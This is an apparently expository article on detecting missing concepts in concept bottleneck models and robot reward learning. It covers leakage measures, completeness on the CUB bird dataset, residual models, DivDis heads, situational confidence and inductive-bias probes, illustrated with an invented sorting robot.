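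This version can detect information that ordinary corrections hide. With the full list, using true values raised the CEM's accuracy on the affected robots by 18.0 points, while using its own rounded answers lowered it by 16.4 points. However, the researchers intervened mostly where the model was uncertain, and rounding a probability of 0.55 up to 1 also discards the model's uncertainty. A loss of accuracy under this test therefore doesn't always mean that a score encodes another concept.

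### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues also measure leakage directly. If c is the true value of a concept, ĉ the model's prediction and y the label, the concepts-task leakage of that concept is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

One measure of leakage is the extra information that a concept's predicted value carries about the label, beyond what its true value carries, as a share of the label's uncertainty. In the invented example, the true value of "metal" carries no information about danger and the predicted probability carries the full bit, so the score is 1. A second measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much information two concepts' predicted values carry about each other with how much their true values carry about each other.

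These scores can distinguish models with similar concept and label accuracy. On an artificial dataset, one model got 99.3% of concepts and 99.0% of labels right, and another got 99.5% and 99.1%. When the researchers supplied the true concepts, the first model did as well as a label predictor trained on true values, but the second scored 30 percentage points lower. Both leakage scores were higher for the second model. Across eight versions of five datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

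The researchers then removed a large share of the concepts and retrained their models at several values of λ. Leakage was higher with the incomplete list in 14 of 15 comparisons. It was also higher in 7 of 9 comparisons when the list was complete but the label predictor was too simple for the task. High leakage, like a low completeness score, can therefore come from either a missing concept or a weak label predictor.

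A low leakage score does not guarantee that the concept list is complete either. In a single run with the robots' incomplete list, concepts-task leakage was 0.098 for the CEM and 0.002 for the energy-based model. Before an intervention, the energy-based model predicts the label from the image, so information about feet can reach the label without passing through a concept score, and neither leakage measure covers that route.

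### Where the accuracy on bird photographs comes from

Researchers often test concept bottleneck models on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. One annotator marked 312 attributes in each photograph. The usual version keeps 112 of these and gives every photograph of a species the same values, chosen by majority vote. A photograph can therefore have the label "black legs" even when the legs are out of view.

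*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the majority labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. The majority labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so a model that recognises the species can get all 112 right without examining the beak or the legs. Concept accuracies of around 95%, which the researchers' own models reached, therefore partly reflect how well the models recognise species.

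The researchers next tested how well the concepts alone predict the species by training several classifiers on the annotations of individual photographs. The best reached 37.5% accuracy. A CEM trained on the same annotations and given the photographs reached 67.5%. Using these figures in the completeness formula, with chance at 0.5%, the 112 concepts recover only about 55% of the CEM's advantage over guessing. Some of the CEM's extra accuracy may be legitimate, because the annotations contain many mistakes and yes-or-no labels omit degrees of a property that an image can show. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as a rough reference point instead of a strict limit.

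Some of the CEM's extra accuracy came from information outside the concept scores. A linear classifier given only those scores was right 52.2% of the time, but one given the internal vectors was right 68.6% of the time, about the same as the full model.

The scores themselves can also carry information about the species. The researchers trained a family of models on the majority labels and restricted how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on:

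| What each concept score depends on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patches 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patches 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patches 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, concept accuracy fell by about 5 points and species accuracy by 29. Much of the information about the species therefore seems to have come from outside the patch that showed the concept. Results for the smallest patches are harder to interpret because those patches may be too small to show a wing pattern.

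Even in the model limited to 33-pixel patches and trained on majority labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often depended on the bird's head, which is a good clue to its species. Blurring the head changed the predicted species in 49.4% of the cases tested, compared with 13.9% for other parts. Annotations of individual photographs reduced this reliance. A high score for "striped wing" may therefore be a false presence, produced only because the head looks like that of a species with striped wings.

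### From 112 concepts to 22

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several models on CUB and on a version with only 22 of the 112 concepts. They made a similar comparison with photographs of 50 kinds of animal, reducing 85 concepts to nine. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the CEM's advantage over the hard model in percentage points:

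| Concept list | Linear classifier on true values | Hard model | CEM | Advantage of CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 100.0 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 0.9 |
| Birds, 22 concepts | 84.9 | 47.9 | 64.8 | 16.9 |
| Animals, 85 concepts | 100.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 0.3 |
| Animals, 9 concepts | 76.2 | 68.2 | 91.9 | 23.7 |

With nine concepts, the CEM identified animals more accurately than the linear classifier that was given the true values of all nine. In this dataset, all images of the same animal have the same concept values, so a linear classifier can in principle make full use of them. The CEM must therefore have used other information from the images.

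The comparison with true values would not reveal the gap in the bird list. The 22 remaining concepts predict the species with 84.9% accuracy, well above the CEM's 64.8%. If the engineers divided this accuracy by the CEM's, the 22 concepts would have a completeness of about 1.3, even though 90 concepts are missing from the list.

Comparing the CEM with a hard model works better in these cases. Their accuracy was almost equal with full lists but differed widely with reduced ones. In the cartoon-robot benchmark, the CEM was 8.2 points ahead of the standard model with the incomplete list and 0.3 points behind with the full one. The engineers could train both models on the same data and compare their accuracy. A large gap would suggest that the images hold useful information that the list omits.

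A small gap is weaker evidence, because this check cannot detect that "sharp" is missing if the frozen encoder doesn't encode sharpness or if "red" already predicts every label. A completeness score measured against the engineers' own classifier has the same limitation.

### Is leakage worth keeping?

Most researchers in this area treat leakage as a fault to remove, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is a mistake when the concept list is incomplete, as he thinks real lists usually are. On CUB with 22 concepts, a model with minimal leakage classified 47.6% of images correctly. A hybrid model, which also passed 500 unnamed numbers from the image to the label predictor, classified 73.3% correctly. Its concept predictions were almost as good, with an average AUC of 0.937 compared with 0.939. Even a model with no leakage can't fully explain the label from an incomplete list, so he sees little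 reason to accept lower accuracy.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first is that the extra information, R, makes up for what the listed concepts C leave out:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

where Y is the label and X the input. The second is that the information due to each listed concept stays in the part of the representation that an intervention replaces, so that corrections still have their proper effect.

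Some leaky models with the 22-concept list stopped responding to corrections. To fix this, he added a term to the training loss that measures the error in the label when every listed concept has its true value. If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest value this term can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training cannot change H(Y | C), so minimising the term makes R as informative as possible about whatever the concepts leave out. The term also trains the label predictor to use true concept values. Trained with the term, the hybrid model became more accurate when its concepts were corrected.

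Marcou and colleagues found that such training matters most when the extra channel, called a residual, is large. Without it, a model with 20 residual numbers still improved under correction, but one with 500 hardly responded. With it, both improved. Their own model also lets a correction change the residual numbers. It treats concepts and residuals as jointly Gaussian, so when a person raises a concept's score by d, the expected value of a residual changes by

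d × (their covariance) / (variance of the concept's score)

If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, raising the concept's score by 2 raises the residual by 1. With 22 bird concepts, this model reached 68.2% accuracy before any corrections and more than 90% after all of them. The true concepts alone allow only 84.9%, so the residual was adding something useful.

These results are good evidence that a leaky model can still respond properly to corrections, but the evidence that it uses concepts the same way as a low-leakage model is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species and found that the leaky and low-leakage models shared 4.3 of them on average, about as many as two low-leakage models trained from different random starts. However, 500 small weights can together have more effect than five large ones, and the hybrid model's 26-point advantage presumably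 came from those unnamed numbers.

Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be useful when a list is incomplete, but they argue that researchers should find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. This matters for the sorting robot because redness could meet the first condition for benign leakage. If the list contains only "metal" and "large", a residual that carries redness gives the robot everything it needs to predict the training labels, but the robot will still let the glass shard through. Espinosa Zarlenga regards such shortcuts as a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general.

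Engineers who keep a residual can test what information it contains by training one probe to predict redness from it and another to predict sharpness, using equal numbers of examples from all four combinations. If only the redness probe succeeds, the robot's high accuracy on the training set is no reason to trust it with clear glass.

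## Can a missing concept be noticed when nobody has named it?

Someone has to think of sharpness before they can label images as sharp or blunt and fit a probe for it. Engineers who have not thought of it may still notice that a concept is missing if people's answers keep contradicting every candidate on the list.

### Where the candidates come from

AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong has written about how a concept learned in one setting can stop working in another. A guide to his writing, *concept extrapolation key posts*, uses the term "model splintering" for when features stop making sense because the model of the world has changed. To address this, he proposes concept extrapolation, which *Concept Extrapolation* describes as safely extending a concept from a narrow training situation to a more general one. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022)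 gives the example of deciding whether an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

*Technical model refinement formalism*, an early version of the formal theory, defines a model by a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. For the sorting robot, the features might be "red" and "sharp", and the environments might be their four combinations. The training set contains only items that are either both red and sharp or neither, so the other two combinations have probability zero. When a clear glass shard arrives, the engineers have to decide whether "dangerous" goes with redness or sharpness.

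If the features are instead red, metal and large, the shard and the glass pebble fall into the same environment, because none of the three applies to either. The robot's model cannot represent the difference between them, so the system never detects that there is a decision to make.

### Classifiers that disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate*, by Lee, Yao and Finn, automates the search for different readings of the labels. Its method, DivDis, uses a network with a shared part, called the backbone, and several small classifiers on top of it, called heads. Besides the labelled training data, it needs unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use the classifier. The procedure has four steps:

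1. Train every head to predict the training labels.
2. At the same time, train the heads to make statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled examples.
3. Find the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, and ask a person to label a few of them.
4. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

The training loss for the first two steps is

Σ (label loss of head i) + λ₁ Σ I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σ (balance penalty of head i)

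where I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions. The balance penalty discourages a head from giving nearly every unlabelled example the same label.

Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because two heads could use the same feature and always give opposite answers. Suppose the four combinations of colour and sharpness are equally common in the unlabelled photographs. The mutual information between a redness head and a head that always gives the opposite answer is 1 bit, while between a redness head and a sharpness head it is zero. The loss penalises mutual information, so it is lower for the second pair.

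The researchers tested DivDis on images of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training images, every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land, but the unlabelled images also included the other two combinations. An ordinary classifier was right only 7.0% of the time on its worst combination, compared with 82.4% for DivDis. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also did better than two retraining methods that used 128 labels.

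DivDis did worse when the labels had more possible readings. In another test, each input combined four small images, any one of which was enough to predict the training label. The researchers trained four heads and recorded the best head's accuracy for each kind of image. Guessing would score 50%. The last column shows that accuracy rescaled so that guessing is 0% and the paper's upper bound is 100%.

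| Kind of image | Best head | Upper bound | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99% |
| House numbers | 75.1% | 89.7% | 63% |
| Clothing | 66.1% | 77.4% | 59% |
| Photographs of objects | 53.4% | 68.7% | 18% |

If the intended concept had been the object in the photograph, none of the heads would have done much better than guessing. The backbone may have represented the objects poorly, or the heads may have failed to use what it represented. A probe could distinguish these explanations, but someone would first have to think of testing for the objects.

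The researchers trained the backbone along with the heads, so it could learn new features that helped the heads differ. Heads on a frozen encoder can differ only in how they use the features it already has. Two heads may disagree about whether the vector shared by the shard and the pebble means "dangerous", but neither can tell the two items apart. Every head is right exactly half the time on equal numbers of such shards and pebbles, however many heads are added.

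Lee, Yao and Finn prove that, to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to label

2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

randomly chosen examples, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best two heads. For two heads with error rates of 10% and 60%, about 35 labels give 95% certainty. However, the guarantee is only that the chosen head is the best one available, and DivDis returns that head even if it is nearly useless.

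The engineers can turn the last step into a test for a missing concept by setting a pass mark. Suppose two heads disagree on all 16 items that a person labels, and each label supports exactly one head. If the intended concept is unrelated to both, the better head will get 13 or more right only about 2% of the time. A best score of 9 out of 16 should therefore make the engineers doubt both heads. With more heads, they would need a higher pass mark because the best head would be more likely to score well by luck.

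### Feedback that no listed feature explains

Situational confidence, which Bobu and colleagues used in the coffee-cup experiments to judge how well the robot's hypotheses explained a person's actions, comes from a model of how people choose. The robot assumes that the person wants a path with a low cost, and that the cost is a weighted sum of three features: wasted motion, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. If θ is the list of weights and Φ(x) gives the feature totals for path x, the person chooses x with probability

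P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x̄))

where the sum runs over the possible paths x̄. The number β is the situational confidence. When it is 0, the person is equally likely to choose any path, whatever the weights. When it is large, the person almost always chooses the path with the lowest cost.

Many methods fix β in advance, so they must explain every path by adjusting the weights. Bobu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer β and the weights together. In the demonstration experiments, they compared 19 sets of weights at nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, and approximated the sum with 1,500 sampled paths.

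A small invented case shows why β falls when a feature is missing. Suppose there are three paths. Their costs are 0, 1 and 2 if the person wants to avoid the laptop, and 1, 0 and 2 if the person wants to stay near the table. The table gives the probability of the person's choice under each explanation:

| Path chosen | Explanation | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | avoid the laptop | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
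| First | stay near the table | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Third | avoid the laptop | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Third | stay near the table | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

If the person chooses the first path, the best explanation is "avoid the laptop" with a high β. The person might instead choose the third path to keep the cup away from their body, a concept the robot lacks. Both of the robot's explanations then fit best when β is 0, so it has low confidence in each.

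Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate avoiding the laptop, which the robot did know about. Ten of the demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. Two people had moved the cup too close to the laptop, so the most likely β was only about 1 when all 12 demonstrations were pooled, compared with about 100 for one good demonstration, but the robot still identified the right weights.

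They also studied corrections, in which a person pushes the arm as it moves. To estimate β quickly enough to respond, the robot compares the actual push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ measures how much people dislike effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table. A push of 3 units down and 1 sideways has a squared size of 10, compared with 9 for the downward part alone, so the difference is 1. If the sideways part is 4 units, the difference is 25 − 9 = 16, and the estimated confidence is 16 times lower than for the first push. The robot has no feature that explains why anyone would put so much effort into pushing sideways.

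The robot then uses β̂ to estimate the probability that the push concerned a known feature, and scales its learning by that probability. If the probability is near zero, its weights barely change.

In a study with 12 participants, people corrected either the height of a cup or its angle. For each kind of correction, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. When the feature was missing, estimating β brought the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one than using a fixed β (p = 0.001). Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes to other parts of the task. When the robot had the feature, the methods did not differ significantly, which is encouraging but does not show that they performed equally well.

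### Is the concept missing, or is the person careless?

Low confidence can also mean that the person is careless or that the robot models human behavior poorly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person, but their experiments suggest that collecting more feedback can help.

In one experiment, people were asked to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's formula added up the distance from the table at every point, so the ideal path dropped to the table at once. Most people lowered the cup gradually, and a single demonstration left several sets of weights plausible. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot identified the right weights with reasonably high confidence. But when people were trying to avoid their own bodies, and their paths did not also happen to avoid the laptop, pooling the demonstrations made the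 lowest confidence values even more likely.

The sorting robot's engineers can use repeat labelling in a similar way. Suppose a label contradicts the candidate list, and people make independent mistakes on 5% of items. A second person who labels the same item will contradict the list only 5% of the time if the first person was careless, but 95% of the time if the list lacks the needed concept. A second contradiction is therefore 19 times as likely if the concept is missing.

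Two people can also make the same mistake, so the engineers should still examine some of the actual items.

Exceptions caused by a missing concept should also be predictable from the image, whereas careless mistakes usually aren't. The engineers could train a separate network on the original images to predict which labels will contradict the list. If it succeeds on new items, they have evidence of a gap and a set of images in which to look for it. The robot's frozen encoder is unsuitable for this because it may be the part that lacks the concept.

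### Teaching a feature without naming it

A robot that detects a missing feature still has to learn it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for help when its confidence falls below a threshold. The person responds with feature traces, which are movements from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. For example, to teach the robot to keep away from a laptop, the person moves the arm outwards from above the laptop in several directions, one at a time.

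The robot trains a small neural network, φ, to give each position a value between 0 and 1. The training objective assumes that the person ranks position s above position s′ with probability

exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Each position in a trace should have a higher value than every later one. The starting positions of different traces should have about equal values, and so should the end positions. Ten traces of 20 positions each give 1,900 ordered pairs and 90 ties to train on. The robot adds φ to its list of features with a weight of zero, then returns to the push it could not explain and updates the weights.

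The researchers report that this approach produced goals that generalised better than those learned from demonstrations of the whole task, and that it needed much less human input. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to a setting where people teach the features one at a time before teaching the whole task. This relies on people knowing which features the robot needs.

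The new network learns from the raw positions and orientations of the arm and the objects rather than from the old features, so it can find something those features could not express. The researchers had trouble training it on positions and orientations together because the two were spuriously correlated, so they presented results for networks trained on only one or the other. A feature learned from traces can end up tracking a correlate of the concept, as a probe can.

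The robot's engineers could make a sharpness trace by photographing a knife repeatedly as they grind its edge flat. They should train the new feature on the original images, in case the frozen encoder does not encode sharpness.

### How a model learns new tasks

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, look for misfit in how a trained model generalises from a few new examples. When the examples leave several answers open, the model tends towards some of them, and this tendency is its inductive bias. The researchers propose a structure, such as the board in Othello, and test whether the model generalises as if it used that structure. For a yes-or-no output, their inductive-bias probe works as follows:

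1. Decide which inputs are in the same state. In Othello, two sequences of moves are in the same state if they lead to the same board.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and draw 100 examples.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on those examples and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with 100 sets of random labels.

They then calculate two scores from pairs of inputs:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

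distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

They rescale both so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A model needs to do well on both, because a model that gives every input the same prediction respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish between states.

This test still relies partly on naming, since someone has to propose the states. But nobody has to choose how to describe them, because the probe uses only whether two inputs share a state. Ordinary linear probes, by contrast, gave very different results depending on whether Othello discs were labelled by colour or by player.

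For their main experiment, the researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then applied a version of the probe for continuous outputs, fine-tuning the model on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

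They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A simple method given the true state recovered the correct law every time.

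The comparison is slightly unfair because a model could learn almost nothing about a planet's mass from its path in the main simulations, where the planets did not affect one another and the sun barely moved. But the researchers also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it did no better. Its predictions were still poor in a separate test of the directions and relative sizes of forces within each orbit, where the masses cancel out. Missing information about mass therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole failure.

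The Othello results show why a low score is weak evidence that the representation lacks the structure. The last column gives accuracy on a new task, which was to say whether black or white had more discs:

| Transformer | Respecting state | Distinguishing state | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not pretrained | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Pretrained on games | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |

Pretraining did not improve either inductive-bias score, but it made the model much better at a task that depends on the board. Vafa and colleagues report that models with better scores tended to do better on three such tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. This comparison within one architecture does not follow that pattern. The pretrained model probably had useful information about the board that it did not use when given only 100 examples with random labels.

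The probe may be more useful for finding which differences a model ignores. Different Othello boards can allow the same legal moves, and training required the models only to predict legal moves. Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of different boards that had the same legal moves with pairs that did not. All the models gave more similar predictions for boards with the same legal moves, which suggests that they partly ignored differences that had not mattered in training.

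The sorting robot's engineers could group items by how staff handle them, with broken glass in one group and smooth pebbles in another, without stating what separates the groups. They would give each group a random label, fine-tune a copy of the robot's model on a few items, and test it on others. If the copy repeatedly gave new glass shards the pebbles' label, the engineers would know which items to compare when looking for the difference.

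### When the missing concept never changes the answer

None of these methods would detect the gap if every item were still either both red and sharp or neither. Heads for redness and sharpness would agree on every unlabelled photograph, so DivDis would make their predictions differ instead of keeping both heads. "Red" would explain all of a person's feedback, so the robot's confidence would stay high. The inductive-bias probe would find only two states, and a model using colour alone could treat items in the same state alike and tell the two states apart perfectly. Completeness scores fail for the same reason.

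The engineers need exceptions, and the number of labels they need depends on how common the exceptions are. Suppose "red" is the only candidate and people mislabel 2% of items at random. The table gives the number of randomly chosen items needed for an 80% chance of noticing that more than 2% of labels contradict "red", with a false-alarm rate of about 5%:

| Items on which red and sharp disagree | Labels that contradict "red" | Items needed |
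|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | no number is enough |
| 1% | 3% | about 1,600 |
| 5% | 7% | about 100 |
| 20% | 21% | about 14 |

Collecting exceptions on purpose is harder when nobody has named the concept, because the engineers do not know what would count as an exception. They can widen the range of items, ask people about pairs that another encoder separates and theirs does not, or ask staff to bring items they think the robot would get wrong. Someone who has cut a hand on clear glass may well bring a shard without having seen the candidate list.

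A longer list of candidates can make a missing concept harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues warn that when a robot can consider many possible goals, one of them may explain the feedback even though none is right. If a list contains 1,000 irrelevant concepts, each independently true of half the items, the chance that at least one matches ten labels perfectly is about 62%. With 20 labels, the chance falls to about 0.1%, so engineers who lengthen the list should also collect more labels, from items as varied as they can find.
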